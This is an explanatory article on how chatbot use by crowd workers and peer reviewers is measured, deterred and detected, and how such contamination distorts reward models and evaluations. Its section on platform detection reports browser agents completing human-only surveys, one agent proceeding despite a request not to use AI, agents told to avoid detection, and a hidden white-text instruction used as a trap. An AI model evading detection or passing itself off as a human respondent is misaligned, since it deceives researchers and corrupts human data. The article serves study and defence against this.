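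This is good evidence that switching between these two policies hardly affects outcomes, at least for authors and reviewers who accept either. It says much less about the effect of using a model, because the ban changed behaviour only modestly. Pangram flagged 51.8% of reviews from reviewers assigned to the ban and 64.6% from those assigned to the permissive policy, a difference of 12.8 points. If AI use raised a score by 0.14 points, as at ICLR 2024, the average scores of the two groups should differ by

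$$0.128 \times 0.14 \approx 0.02$$

points. The two conferences use different scales, so this is only a rough guide, but 0.02 is well inside the interval. Kim and colleagues rightly point out that the policies did change how much reviewers used AI. Even so, the trial was too imprecise to confirm or refute an effect as small as the one at ICLR.

### Feedback on a finished review

A model can also comment on a review after the reviewer has written it. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested this at ICLR 2025 by randomly selecting about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet privately pointed out vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. The system didn't have access to the scores or propose new criticisms,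 and reviewers could ignore its feedback.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. In the feedback group, authors' replies to reviews were 6% longer and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. Score changes did not differ significantly between the groups. Of the papers with at least one review selected for feedback, 32.3% were accepted, compared with 30.8% of papers with none, which was also not a significant difference.

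Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. This supports the claim that feedback can improve reviews, but the sample included only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The comparison also included no reviews revised without AI feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from reviewers rereading their work.

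Unaided reviewers also miss a lot. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned an error that the experimenters had planted in a paper, whereas GPT-4 could find some such errors.

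## A randomized test of ways to keep crowd answers human

ICML's ban on language models changed reviewers' behaviour only modestly. West's group had found much the same among crowd workers in July 2023. It randomly assigned 720 people on Prolific to nine versions of a summarizing task, most of them designed to discourage chatbot use. The strictest versions reduced estimated use from 27.6% to about 16%. Chatbots can now read images and operate web pages, which has weakened some of these measures and given one of them a new purpose.

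### Requests and hurdles

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports the experiment, which took place twenty days after the group's first measurement on Prolific. Workers again read a medical abstract of about 400 words and summarized it in at least 100, now for £10 an hour. The researchers ended the instructions in one of three ways:

- With no request, they told workers only that they expected high-quality summaries and would inspect some of them.
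- With the indirect request, they asked workers to "please do your best to summarize the abstract in your own words".
- With the direct request, they wrote that "it is important that you do not use ChatGPT (or other AI models)" and added that they would be monitoring for such tools.

They combined each ending with each of three page designs. Some workers saw an ordinary page. Others saw the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy its text into a chatbot. The rest saw a page whose code disabled copying and pasting. Each of the nine combinations had about 80 workers.

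The main measure of chatbot use was the average probability from the group's classifier. The researchers also asked workers afterwards whether they had used AI, and promised to pay them regardless of their answer. As a third measure, they counted two signs that rarely occur without a chatbot. One was finishing the task in under about two and a quarter minutes, the time it would take someone who reads 400 words a minute and types 80. The other was pasted text that ended in four extra line breaks, which ChatGPT's web page added when people selected an answer in a certain way.

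The classifier's estimates, with 95% intervals, come from the preprint:

| Page design | No request | Indirect request | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page | 27.6% (21.0–34.6) | 28.5% (21.7–35.8) | 24.0% (18.6–29.6) |
| Abstract as image | 21.5% (16.0–27.4) | 19.8% (14.2–25.8) | 15.9% (11.9–20.3) |
| Pasting disabled | 24.1% (18.3–30.4) | 19.3% (14.6–24.5) | 15.8% (11.8–20.4) |

A direct request with either hurdle worked best. The relative fall is

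$$\frac{27.6 - 15.8}{27.6} \approx 0.43$$

or 43%, which the researchers describe somewhat generously as "nearly 50%".

The direct request lowered estimated use by 5.8 percentage points and the indirect one by 1.9, averaged over the three page designs. The image lowered it by 7.6 points and disabling pasting by 7.0, averaged over the three requests. Only the indirect request's effect was not significant (*P* = 0.38). A direct request on an ordinary page, the only step many researchers would take, lowered the estimate only from 27.6% to 24.0%, and chance could easily explain a difference of that size between two groups of 80. The direct request also came with a warning about monitoring, so the experiment can't show whether workers complied out of consideration or fear of getting caught.

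### Less use or less admission?

The direct request seems to have done more to stop workers from admitting they used a chatbot than to stop them from using one. On the ordinary page, the share who admitted it fell from 15.8% with no request to 3.0% with a direct one, while the classifier's estimate of use hardly changed. The promise of payment evidently didn't reassure everyone, since only 11 of the 31 workers whose speed or pasted text showed they had used AI admitted it.

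Those two signs also became rarer, falling from 10.9% of workers with no measures to none with a direct request and pasting disabled. But disabling pasting also stops workers from pasting extra line breaks, which were one of the signs, so part of that drop doesn't reflect less chatbot use.

The classifier is the best of the three measures of chatbot use here because it doesn't depend on pasting, but its errors could distort the 43% reduction in either direction. If it misclassified some human summaries as model-written, those summaries make up a larger share of the remaining 16% than of the original rate, and the interventions reduced real chatbot use by more than 43%. If workers who had to retype a chatbot's answer also reworded it, the classifier may have missed them, and the real reduction was smaller.

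The hurdles probably worked by removing the time saved by using a chatbot. Workers who admitted using AI spent 21.9% less time on the task than the others, but with a hurdle in place, chatbot users were not significantly faster by any of the three measures. People who often used chatbots in daily life were 18.7 percentage points more likely to use one for the summary. Younger workers were also slightly more likely to do so, by 0.18 points per year of age, or about 5 points over 30 years. Knowing that researchers were studying chatbot use on these platforms made no significant difference.

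### What the measures cost

The direct request led people to keep fewer of each abstract's key terms in their summaries. The researchers had marked the terms describing the study's participants, treatment and outcomes, and the share that appeared in the summaries fell by 5.8% with a direct request (*P* = 0.003). The result was similar among summaries that the classifier labelled as human, so a drop in chatbot summaries doesn't fully explain it. The researchers suspect that workers became reluctant to copy phrases from the abstract after being warned about AI.

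Veselovsky and colleagues call these summaries lower in quality, which may be too harsh, because counting key terms rewards copying and penalizes good paraphrases. But the change is a problem even if the summaries were just as good. Researchers studying how people condense a text need them to do it as they normally would, and the instruction meant to protect human behaviour altered it.

Disabling pasting has a different drawback. Researchers lose the paste records, which were the best independent evidence that the group's classifier worked. Veselovsky and colleagues warn that strict measures may leave fewer chatbot users in the data but make the remaining ones harder to find. A researcher who only wants to reduce chatbot use might accept this, but one who has to estimate how much is left probably shouldn't.

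### Help, delegation and suspicion

The 2023 experiment dealt with people who get help from a chatbot. Rilla and colleagues call this partial mediation, and it ranges from translating the instructions to having a model write the answer. In what they call full delegation, a program completes the study with little or no human involvement. They also describe a "spillover" on people who don't use a model but expect others to. A player in an online trust game may cooperate less if she suspects her partner is a bot, and a survey participant may avoid phrases that sound like ChatGPT. The missing key terms in the EPFL experiment could be an example of spillover.

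The distinction matters because a measure against one problem can worsen another. Every warning about AI reminds honest participants that they may be dealing with a machine or be mistaken for one. Rilla and colleagues therefore recommend using several mild measures together, but don't expect any combination to remove all model-written answers.

### The 2023 measures today

Showing the text as an image is now the most outdated of the methods, and the 2023 estimate of its effect is a poor guide to how well it would work today. OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to read images in September 2023, two months after the experiment, so a worker can now upload a screenshot.

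Disabling pasting still makes it tedious to bring an answer back into the form. Xu and Malkin tried it in 2025 with 51 people on Mechanical Turk and estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used a chatbot. They suspected 83.7% of participants there of using AI when pasting was possible, but the two figures aren't comparable because the higher one relies heavily on paste records. With pasting disabled, almost three in ten participants gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Another 13.7% sent no typing data, probably because they had disabled the page's code. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to allow pasting and record it, though they think blocking it might work better on other platforms.

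Their test of a direct request was inconclusive. On Prolific, they asked 50 people not to use AI and to agree to complete the survey without it. None were suspected of using it, compared with four of the 50 people who didn't get the request, but a true rate of about 7% could also produce zero out of 50. A separate request on Prolific is now partly a reminder, since the company already tells participants not to use AI unless a task calls for it, according to Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks*.

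The request turned out to be more useful against programs that operate a browser. Xu and Malkin's test of commercial agents used three versions of their survey. Gemini's agent refused them all, and the other two completed them as follows:

| Survey version | Completed by Claude's agent | Completed by Perplexity's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Request not to use AI | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
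| Pasting disabled | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Perplexity's agent went ahead despite the request in seven cases, and each time it chose the option saying it couldn't guarantee not to use AI. Telling the agents to avoid detection made them less likely to finish the ordinary survey, apparently because the instruction alerted them that the researchers wanted human answers.

This protection depends on how companies train their agents, and a determined cheat can use a purpose-built program like Westwood's instead. But a sentence asking for human answers takes almost no effort to add, and it stops at least some of the agents an ordinary worker is likely to have.

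### Detection by the platform

Prolific released its check for AI-assisted written answers in May 2025 and another for automated respondents in February 2026. According to the company's guide for researchers, *What are authenticity checks?*, the first looks for behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs while someone answers an open-ended question, and the second looks for scripted behaviour on every type of question. The second could therefore catch a program that only ticks boxes, but neither is designed to catch a person who asks a chatbot on their phone which box to tick.

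Prolific advertises a low rate of false flags for the first check, but that rate doesn't measure how many AI-assisted answers the check misses. Prolific's *Methodological justification pack* reports that the check catches about four in five AI-assisted answers and is 88.4% accurate overall. So a survey with no flagged answers may still contain some written by a model.

*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes Prolific's pilot of the second check in more detail. In the pilot, 125 people each took a survey once, and five agents took it 25 times each. Prolific built one of the agents to escape detection. The survey contained several other traps, so the test also compares methods that any researcher can use.

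| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's check | 100% | 0% |
| Mouse movements | 94% | 4% |
| Google's reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Questions that people shouldn't be able to answer | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency between answers | 30% | 15% |

Models are good at following simple instructions, so ordinary attention checks, such as "please select 'strongly agree'", are bad at detecting them. The visual illusions caught every agent but would also have excluded nearly a third of the people.

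Real surveys are likely to be harder than this one. The human participants had the highest approval ratings on Prolific, and Gordon notes that the thresholds for mouse movements need adjusting for every survey. A study by Rilla and colleagues, in which nobody knew who was human, had less clear results. They hid an instruction in white text, and 16 participants followed it by including the word "hazelnut" in an answer. Only two of the 16 also had a low reCAPTCHA score, although the threshold was more lenient than Gordon's. A few other participants passed every check but submitted identical nonsense.

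Xu and Malkin's typing records are more transparent than Prolific's check, since researchers can collect them with their own code and decide what counts as suspicious. Too many honest participants switched tabs often for that to be a reliable sign, and suspected chatbot users clicked the mouse about as many times as everyone else. Large pastes were much more informative. Even the agent that didn't paste left a trace, because text appeared in the form without any keystrokes while the page registered mouse movements. Future agents may imitate human typing, and a record of keystrokes can never prove that the typist thought of the words.

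### Identity checks and supervision

A platform can also try to check that a real person owns each account. Prolific verifies identity documents and phone numbers when people join, later asks for unannounced video checks that a bot shouldn't be able to pass, and suspends accounts that fail. These checks make it harder to run many accounts or take over someone else's, but they can't stop a verified person from using a chatbot or an agent afterward.

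Prolific also promises researchers double their money back for automated submissions, but only for those that its own check flags, according to its page *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*

Supervision gives stronger assurance that answers are human. Rilla and colleagues suggest video calls in which participants answer aloud, and for some studies a return to laboratories, where researchers control the computer. Both take far more staff time, and recordings raise privacy concerns. Retraction Watch quotes Gordon as calling a general return to in-person research "extremely regressive", because in-person samples are usually less diverse. His employer sells the alternative, but his objection is fair. Researchers might compromise by supervising a small random part of the sample and comparing it with the rest. Xu and Malkin suggest two cheaper options, screen recording and the locked-down browsers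 that some universities use for exams.

### Pay and the task itself

Several researchers think the real problem is dull tasks. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, two of them, Sulik and Litman, argue that careless people damage more data than bots do. Sulik recommends that researchers take their own survey, or give it to an honest friend, to find out how boring it is.

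That is good advice, but there is little evidence that it would reduce chatbot use. Xu and Malkin expected a longer survey to lead more people to use AI. They suspected 2% of participants in the ten-minute version of using it and 8% in the five-minute version, a difference that wasn't significant. Both versions are short, and the longer one paid proportionally more, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of fatigue in an hour-long study.

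Neither they nor the EPFL group tested whether higher pay helps. The EPFL group paid £9 an hour in its first Prolific study and £10 in its second, and estimated chatbot use without countermeasures fell from 35.2% to 27.6%. But the intervals overlap, and the researchers didn't randomize pay. A higher piece rate also might not be enough, because it rewards fast chatbot work as well as honest work.

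### Fairness to workers

A worker who uses a chatbot hasn't necessarily cheated, as Veselovsky and colleagues caution. The worker may use it to translate a question, to check the grammar of their own opinion, or to write a summary, reasonably assuming that the buyer just wants a good one. Veselovsky and colleagues also ask whether text corrected by a spellchecker would count as synthetic. Janet Xu, who co-wrote the survey in which 34% of participants reported using language models, tells Stanford Graduate School of Business that using them isn't "unilaterally bad or wrong".

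Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that researchers first ask whether they need data that represents human behaviour or opinions, and whether the diversity of the answers matters. If the answer to both is no, they may not need to ban chatbots. They could allow them and ask workers to say how they used them, which would at least remove the reason to hide it. The 2023 experiment didn't test whether people report their use more honestly when they have permission from the start, and that remains an open question. Its workers learned only after finishing the task that they could safely admit to using a chatbot, and some had just read a warning that the researchers were monitoring them.

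Mistakes in enforcing a ban fall on workers, who have little power to contest them. A rejected worker loses the fee, and Prolific says rejections also affect access to later studies. In *What are authenticity checks?*, Prolific tells workers that honest people have very little to worry about because the error rate is only 0.6%. That rate applies to each submission, so someone who honestly completes 200 studies with the check can expect about one false flag. People who draft their answers in another program are probably flagged more often, because they paste more than most.

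Wrong flags also make up a larger share of all flags when the check misses AI-assisted answers. If 5% of a survey's written answers are AI-assisted and the check catches four in five of them, about one flag in eight is wrong.

Prolific's *What is an authenticity check?* recommends reading the flagged answer, considering the participant's explanation and sending doubtful cases to the company's support team. Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses?* distinguishes rejecting a submission from leaving it out of the analysis. Leaving it out seems the better default, because a worker who is wrongly rejected loses money and future work, while a researcher who wrongly excludes a submission loses one data point. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the people they suspected.

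But they also argue that Prolific's rules make it too hard to report misuse and that platforms need reputation systems with real consequences. If suspected chatbot users always get paid, honest workers have to compete with them for places in studies. Leaving answers out can also make the sample less representative, if people who write in a second language are more likely to use a chatbot for help.

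### A checklist for researchers' own use

Researchers, too, use language models to write test materials, sort answers or stand in for participants. Feuerriegel, Barrie and many co-authors, including West and Horta Ribeiro, published *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) to make such uses easier to assess. The 14 items on the checklist, called GUIDE-LLM, include the exact model version, the full prompts, how people checked the output, and any ties to companies.

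The team chose the items in two rounds of voting, with 68 experts in the first and 80 in the second, and kept those that more than two thirds wanted. They acknowledge that some voters were also authors and that some parts of the world were poorly represented. Researchers have begun to use the list. For example, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) records that GPT-4o and later GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the explanations shown to participants, that two of the researchers compared these with experts' explanations, and that participants never interacted with a model.

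None of the 14 items covers whether *participants* used a chatbot, or what the researchers did to prevent or detect it. A study can meet every item and still rely on contaminated human data. Xu and Malkin want researchers to report these precautions, and reviewers to insist on it, because most papers now mention little more than an attention check or a manual review.

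## What model-written answers do to feedback training and evaluation

The classifier estimated that about 16% of summaries were still model-written under the strictest precautions in the EPFL experiment. Such answers can look better than human ones, so a buyer who checks quality may not notice them. In preference data, they can do more harm than careless human votes, because chatbots tend to err in the same direction. It is much less certain how often this happens in the data that companies train on.

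### Good summaries that resemble each other

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* also compared the content of the summaries. Those the classifier labelled as model-written kept 40.1% of the abstracts' key terms (interval 36.9% to 43.2%), compared with 31.2% (29.9% to 32.6%) for the human ones. The difference was similar when the researchers sorted the summaries by what workers admitted, or by speed and pasted text. In the lab's 2019 telephone experiment, keeping key terms had correlated highly with people's ratings of quality.

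A summary can score well on key-term counts by copying the abstract, but copying doesn't seem to explain the models' advantage. Among the pasted summaries in the group's first Prolific study, no model-written one shared more than 40% of its text with the abstract, while five human-written ones shared more than 50%.

The model-written summaries were also more alike than the human ones. For every pair of summaries of the same abstract, the researchers found the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with or without other words in between. The average overlap, which they call homogeneity, was 45.6% among model-written summaries and 27.1% among human ones. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning as well as wording, was 91.4 for the model-written summaries and 87.4 for the human ones.

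Part of this similarity may come from the sorting, because a classifier that has learned to recognize ChatGPT's style will pick out texts that share it and miss unusual chatbot text. But the gap in homogeneity is large, and an obvious reason for it is that many workers were giving the same few models the same instructions.

Ordinary quality checks don't detect this problem. A requester usually reads one answer at a time and asks whether it is accurate, complete and fluent. An answer can pass all three checks and still be nearly the same as twenty other workers' answers. Strict checks can even raise the share of model-written answers. Suppose 100 of 300 summaries are model-written, and a requester rejects 10% of those and 30% of the human ones for poor quality. That leaves 90 model-written summaries and 140 human ones, so the model-written share rises from 33% to 39%.

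The buyer loses variety, especially the uncommon answers that the EPFL group calls the "long tail" of human behaviour and preferences. If one reader in twenty wants a blunt two-line reply with no reassurance, a large enough sample of people will include some who say so. A chatbot that answers for all of them may never give that answer, even if it predicts the average reader well.

### How a chatbot's vote changes a reward model

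Developers commonly train reward models with a formula that links scores to choices:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores of answers $a$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the gap between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as $r_a - r_b$ grows. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the recorded votes as well as possible. If a share $p$ of the votes on a pair went to $a$, the gap that fits best is $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

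Suppose 40% of people prefer $a$. The gap is then $\ln(0.4/0.6)$, or about −0.41, and the reward model correctly scores $b$ higher. Now suppose a third of the votes come from workers who paste both answers into a chatbot, and the chatbot picks $a$ 90% of the time, perhaps because $a$ is longer. The share of votes for $a$ becomes

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.40 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.90 \approx 0.57$$

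The gap is now about +0.27, so the reward model has learned the wrong order. Feedback training would then push the language model towards answers like $a$, although most people prefer $b$.

The order flips when the chatbot's share of the votes, $c$, brings the total for $a$ to one half:

$$0.40\,(1 - c) + 0.90\,c = 0.50 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = 0.20$$

Contamination above 20% therefore reverses the preference for this pair. Clearer human preferences take more contamination to reverse. If only 25% of people preferred $a$, the chatbot would have to cast about 38% of the votes.

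The numbers in this example are all invented. The one-third share of votes matches the EPFL group's rough estimate for written summaries in 2023, but the group didn't measure how often workers let a chatbot vote for them. The example also treats each pair separately, whereas a real reward model would apply what it learned from the chatbot's votes to answers that no worker has seen.

Workers who click at random are a smaller problem. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that judges who are tired or lack expertise may answer at random to save effort, though developers often treat their data as a gold standard. The table shows what happens if such workers, instead of the chatbot, cast the extra third of votes.

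| Who casts the last third of the votes | Share of all votes for *a* | Score gap that the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| People who read both answers | 40% | −0.41 |
| Workers who click at random | 43% | −0.27 |
| A chatbot that picks *a* 90% of the time | 57% | +0.27 |

Random votes shrink the gap but never reverse it, and a buyer can make up for the weaker signal by collecting more votes. Errors that all point the same way don't average out, so more votes from the same contaminated source only reinforce the wrong order in the reward model.

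Not every chatbot bias is harmful in this way. Some models tend to pick whichever answer comes first, but this becomes random error if the task page shuffles the order. Shuffling does not remove a preference for long answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists both among the biases that researchers found early on in models used as judges. The generous paper scores in AI-assisted peer reviews could be another such shared bias, if the chatbots caused them.

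Human votes have shared errors too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding a real opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets collected for feedback training, they found that judges' inconsistencies leaned in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent judges, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. So removing every chatbot vote wouldn't leave an accurate record of what people want, particularly on questions of value.

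### Finding copied votes

A vote contains no text for a detector to examine. If buyers instead judged workers by how often they agree with colleagues, they would favor chatbot users in the invented example. When a third of the votes come from the chatbot, a worker who uses it agrees with a randomly chosen colleague about 55% of the time, compared with 49% for a worker who reads the answers.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a score that takes the chatbot's influence into account:

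1. The requester has a popular chatbot answer some of the questions that workers answered.
2. The requester groups the questions by the chatbot's choice, so that one group might contain all the pairs where it picked the first answer.
3. Within each group, the requester counts how often a worker and a colleague give the same answer to the same question.
4. From this, the requester subtracts how often their answers match on two different questions in the group.

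A worker who copies the chatbot gives much the same answer throughout a group. Their answers match a colleague's about as often on different questions as on the same one, and their score is close to zero, as it is for random clicking. Workers who read the answers agree more often on the same question than on different ones, because they react to qualities that the chatbot's choice doesn't capture.

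The researchers checked the assumptions behind the score on two datasets of subjective labels with five common models, then simulated cheating workers. On mixed crowds, their score was the most robust of the methods they compared. It can detect workers who copy or guess on some questions and work honestly on the rest, but it may miss someone who reads the chatbot's answers first and then decides when to follow them. It works best if the requester guesses which model workers are using. It also needs several workers per question, so it can't help with a dataset that has one vote per pair.

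### Repeated training on model output

Some of the concern about contaminated human data comes from experiments that train models on other models' text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia text. They had it write continuations for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that output, and repeated the process. Each run ended with worse models when they used no original text after the first round. When they mixed a random 10% of the original data into every round, performance fell only slightly.

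They call this deterioration model collapse, and it affects rare cases first. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an unusual idea, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 answers to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the idea is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, neither the successor nor any later model has an example to learn from. Real models also make mistakes, which the next generation copies. The later models in the experiment wrote more of the text to which the first model gave a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced.

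In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that developers don't throw away their old data. They trained successive generations of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors rose when they replaced the previous data with each generation's output, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to everything collected so far.

They also proved a version of this for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Suppose the first model has an error of $E$. If new data replace old data, the error after $n$ generations is $nE$. If data accumulate, the newest model's output makes up only a fraction $1/i$ of the data in generation $i$, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks as $1/i^2$. In the simplest case, the total is

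$$E\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \ldots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,E$$

however many generations follow. Having more data isn't enough by itself. When the researchers discarded the old data but generated a larger set each time, the models still got worse, only more slowly.

This is a good answer to the claim that collapse is inevitable, but smaller losses are still possible. In the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the deterioration without stopping it, and details such as glasses disappeared. The "real" children's stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the language experiments contained no human writing and couldn't show whether anything specifically human gets lost.

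Later theory is less reassuring. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% of model-made data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is consistent with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because an error can stay below a limit without continuing to fall.

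Model output can still be very useful if something reliable checks it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked selection of model output worked much better than unchecked output, and in some settings better than the full human-written dataset. But *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that a model trained on checked output ends up imitating the checker, including its errors. A crowd worker who asks a chatbot to do the checking may therefore pass on the chatbot's errors.

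Full collapse seems unlikely in feedback training because developers keep old data, and answers from crowd workers are only part of what they train on. A gradual loss of unusual answers is more plausible, mainly where people write example answers for a model to imitate. None of these experiments trained a reward model on votes, so they provide little evidence about the effects of contaminated preference data over several rounds.

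### Judges that favour related models

Contaminated votes could also distort comparisons between models, because a chatbot may favour models that learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller "student" models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each large model's answers. The three large models then judged pairs of students on two sets of test questions.

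The researchers measured how far a student's win rate, when judged by its own teacher, exceeded its average win rate across both teachers. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference was 23.6% of that average. If the average is 50%, a student wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and about 38% when the other teacher does. Llama and Gemini showed a similar bias (16.4%), but GPT-4o and Llama showed practically none (−0.1%). Qwen students showed the same pattern.

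A second experiment is more relevant to preference data. Li and colleagues first trained Mistral on human-written answers, then had GPT-4o and Gemini choose between pairs of answers, and trained the student models on these choices. The bias fell to 5.2%. This suggests that training on a model's choices passes on much less of its preferences than training on its texts, although the comparison covers only one student model and one pair of judges. In another test, the bias grew with the share of model-written texts in the training data, and the researchers found no safe threshold.

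Style accounts for part of the bias. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the bias between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on math questions and others with a definite answer.

If enough workers secretly used GPT-4o to vote, they would bring its preferences into a test meant to reflect human opinion. The test might then favour models trained on GPT-4o's output, and the organizers would have no reason to suspect it. Li and colleagues didn't study this situation, but it follows from their results.

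The related claim that models favour their *own* answers now has weaker support. A model judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one may be biased, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured.

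In a reading test, for example, Qwen 2.5 7B chose its own wrong answers 30% of the time but chose other models' wrong answers even more often. Some bias remained after the check, most clearly in Gemma 2 9B, which still favoured its own worse answers by 22.9 percentage points on one set of questions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) concludes from this and similar work that most reported self-preference may come from how researchers measured it, while the cause of any remaining bias is disputed.

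This criticism doesn't necessarily apply to the bias towards students. A judge that can't tell two answers apart should split its votes roughly evenly, so uncertainty alone wouldn't make each teacher favour its own student.

### Can models recognize their own text?

One possible reason for such favouritism is that a model recognizes its own writing. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov, Veselovsky, West and colleagues, 2024), a study done at EPFL, tested this with ten models. The researchers asked each model to write "security questions" whose answers would let it identify itself. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose. Finally, each model saw a question with two, three or five answers and had to pick its own. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its maker and varied the order of the rest.

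No model consistently recognized its own answers. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. Weaker models tended to pick the stronger models' answers. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred, so the models had apparently been choosing the answer they rated best. Some did identify themselves more than 90% of the time on certain questions, usually because of a standard opening, a refusal or unusual formatting.

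Other researchers have reported more success. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models could to some extent tell their own text from that of other models and people, and that models that were better at this favoured their own answers more. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B could tell its text from human text and, on most datasets, from other models' text. When the researchers equalized the lengths of the texts, the model could still often tell its text from human text but largely could no longer tell it from other models' text.

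Newer models don't seem much better at this. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten of them, and only four ever named themselves as the writer of a text. They usually credited GPT or Claude, apparently because they associated good writing with those model families.

A judge can favour a text without recognizing it, though. Li and colleagues' judges did no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers, while a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students' style was therefore detectable, and it affected the judges' votes even though they couldn't identify its source. Hiding the models' names from judges is sensible, but it won't remove this bias.

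### How contaminated are real preference data?

None of these studies measured the share of chatbot votes in a company's preference data. Zhang, Pang and colleagues simulated their cheating workers, and Li and colleagues had models cast the votes openly, so their results show only what contamination could do.

The closest evidence comes from academic research, in a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues. Of the 100 researchers surveyed who had crowd-work experience, 58 had used written answers to evaluate model output and 38 to train machine learning models. Among the 44 who had noticed chatbot use, about six said they had left suspicious answers in their data without marking them. Researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience were more likely to have noticed chatbot use (60%). Less experienced researchers may have had cleaner data, or they may have missed it. The survey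 covers written answers, mostly in language research, so it is weak evidence about votes and no evidence about particular companies.

Commercial data could be cleaner, since developers can watch their judges work and end the contracts of those who cheat. But long answers take time to read, so judges have a reason to let a model make even a simple choice for them. *How Humans Help LLMs* notes that developers combine millions of human judgements from public and private sources and can do little about their quality after receiving them. A company that buys such data may know no more than an outsider about where it came from.

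Published instructions to judges can't settle the question either, because they show only what a developer asked for. The EPFL experiment found that a direct request on an ordinary page hardly reduced chatbot use. It would be more useful to know how often supervised and unsupervised judges disagree on the same pairs, or how workers score on a test like the one by Zhang, Pang and colleagues.

### Using AI feedback on purpose

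Developers also deliberately replace human judges with models, through reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A model compares two answers, often according to written principles, and developers use its choices in place of a person's. This costs much less, and model judges can agree closely with people. Li and colleagues report a 96.7% correlation between the ranking of models on Arena-Hard, a test judged by a model, and the ranking from human votes on difficult prompts. If developers are happy to train on a model's judgement, it may not seem to matter that some workers supply it without being asked.

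For some tasks, it doesn't matter much if workers use a chatbot. If a worker has to say which of two programs runs correctly and a chatbot gives the right answer, the buyer has what they paid for. Chatbot labels can also be better than those of a tired or careless person.

A developer who chooses an AI judge knows which model it is and what instructions it follows. They can show it each pair in both orders, avoid using it to compare models trained on its outputs, and keep human votes for questions it judges badly. Some corrections depend on this knowledge. Li and colleagues used a separate set of examples to adjust the scores, which reduced one measure of GPT-4's bias towards related models from 17.8 to 7.3. When annotators use models to vote without disclosing it, the developer doesn't know which judgements to adjust, and several models may be involved.

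Undisclosed use does the most damage when the labels serve as a standard for testing. Suppose a person's labels match another person's 75% of the time, and a model's match a person's 70% of the time. If workers secretly take a third of the reference labels from that model, and it repeats its own labels 95% of the time, its score becomes

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.70 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.95 \approx 0.78$$

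while an honest person's score falls to about 73%. The model now appears to be better than people at a task on which it is actually worse.

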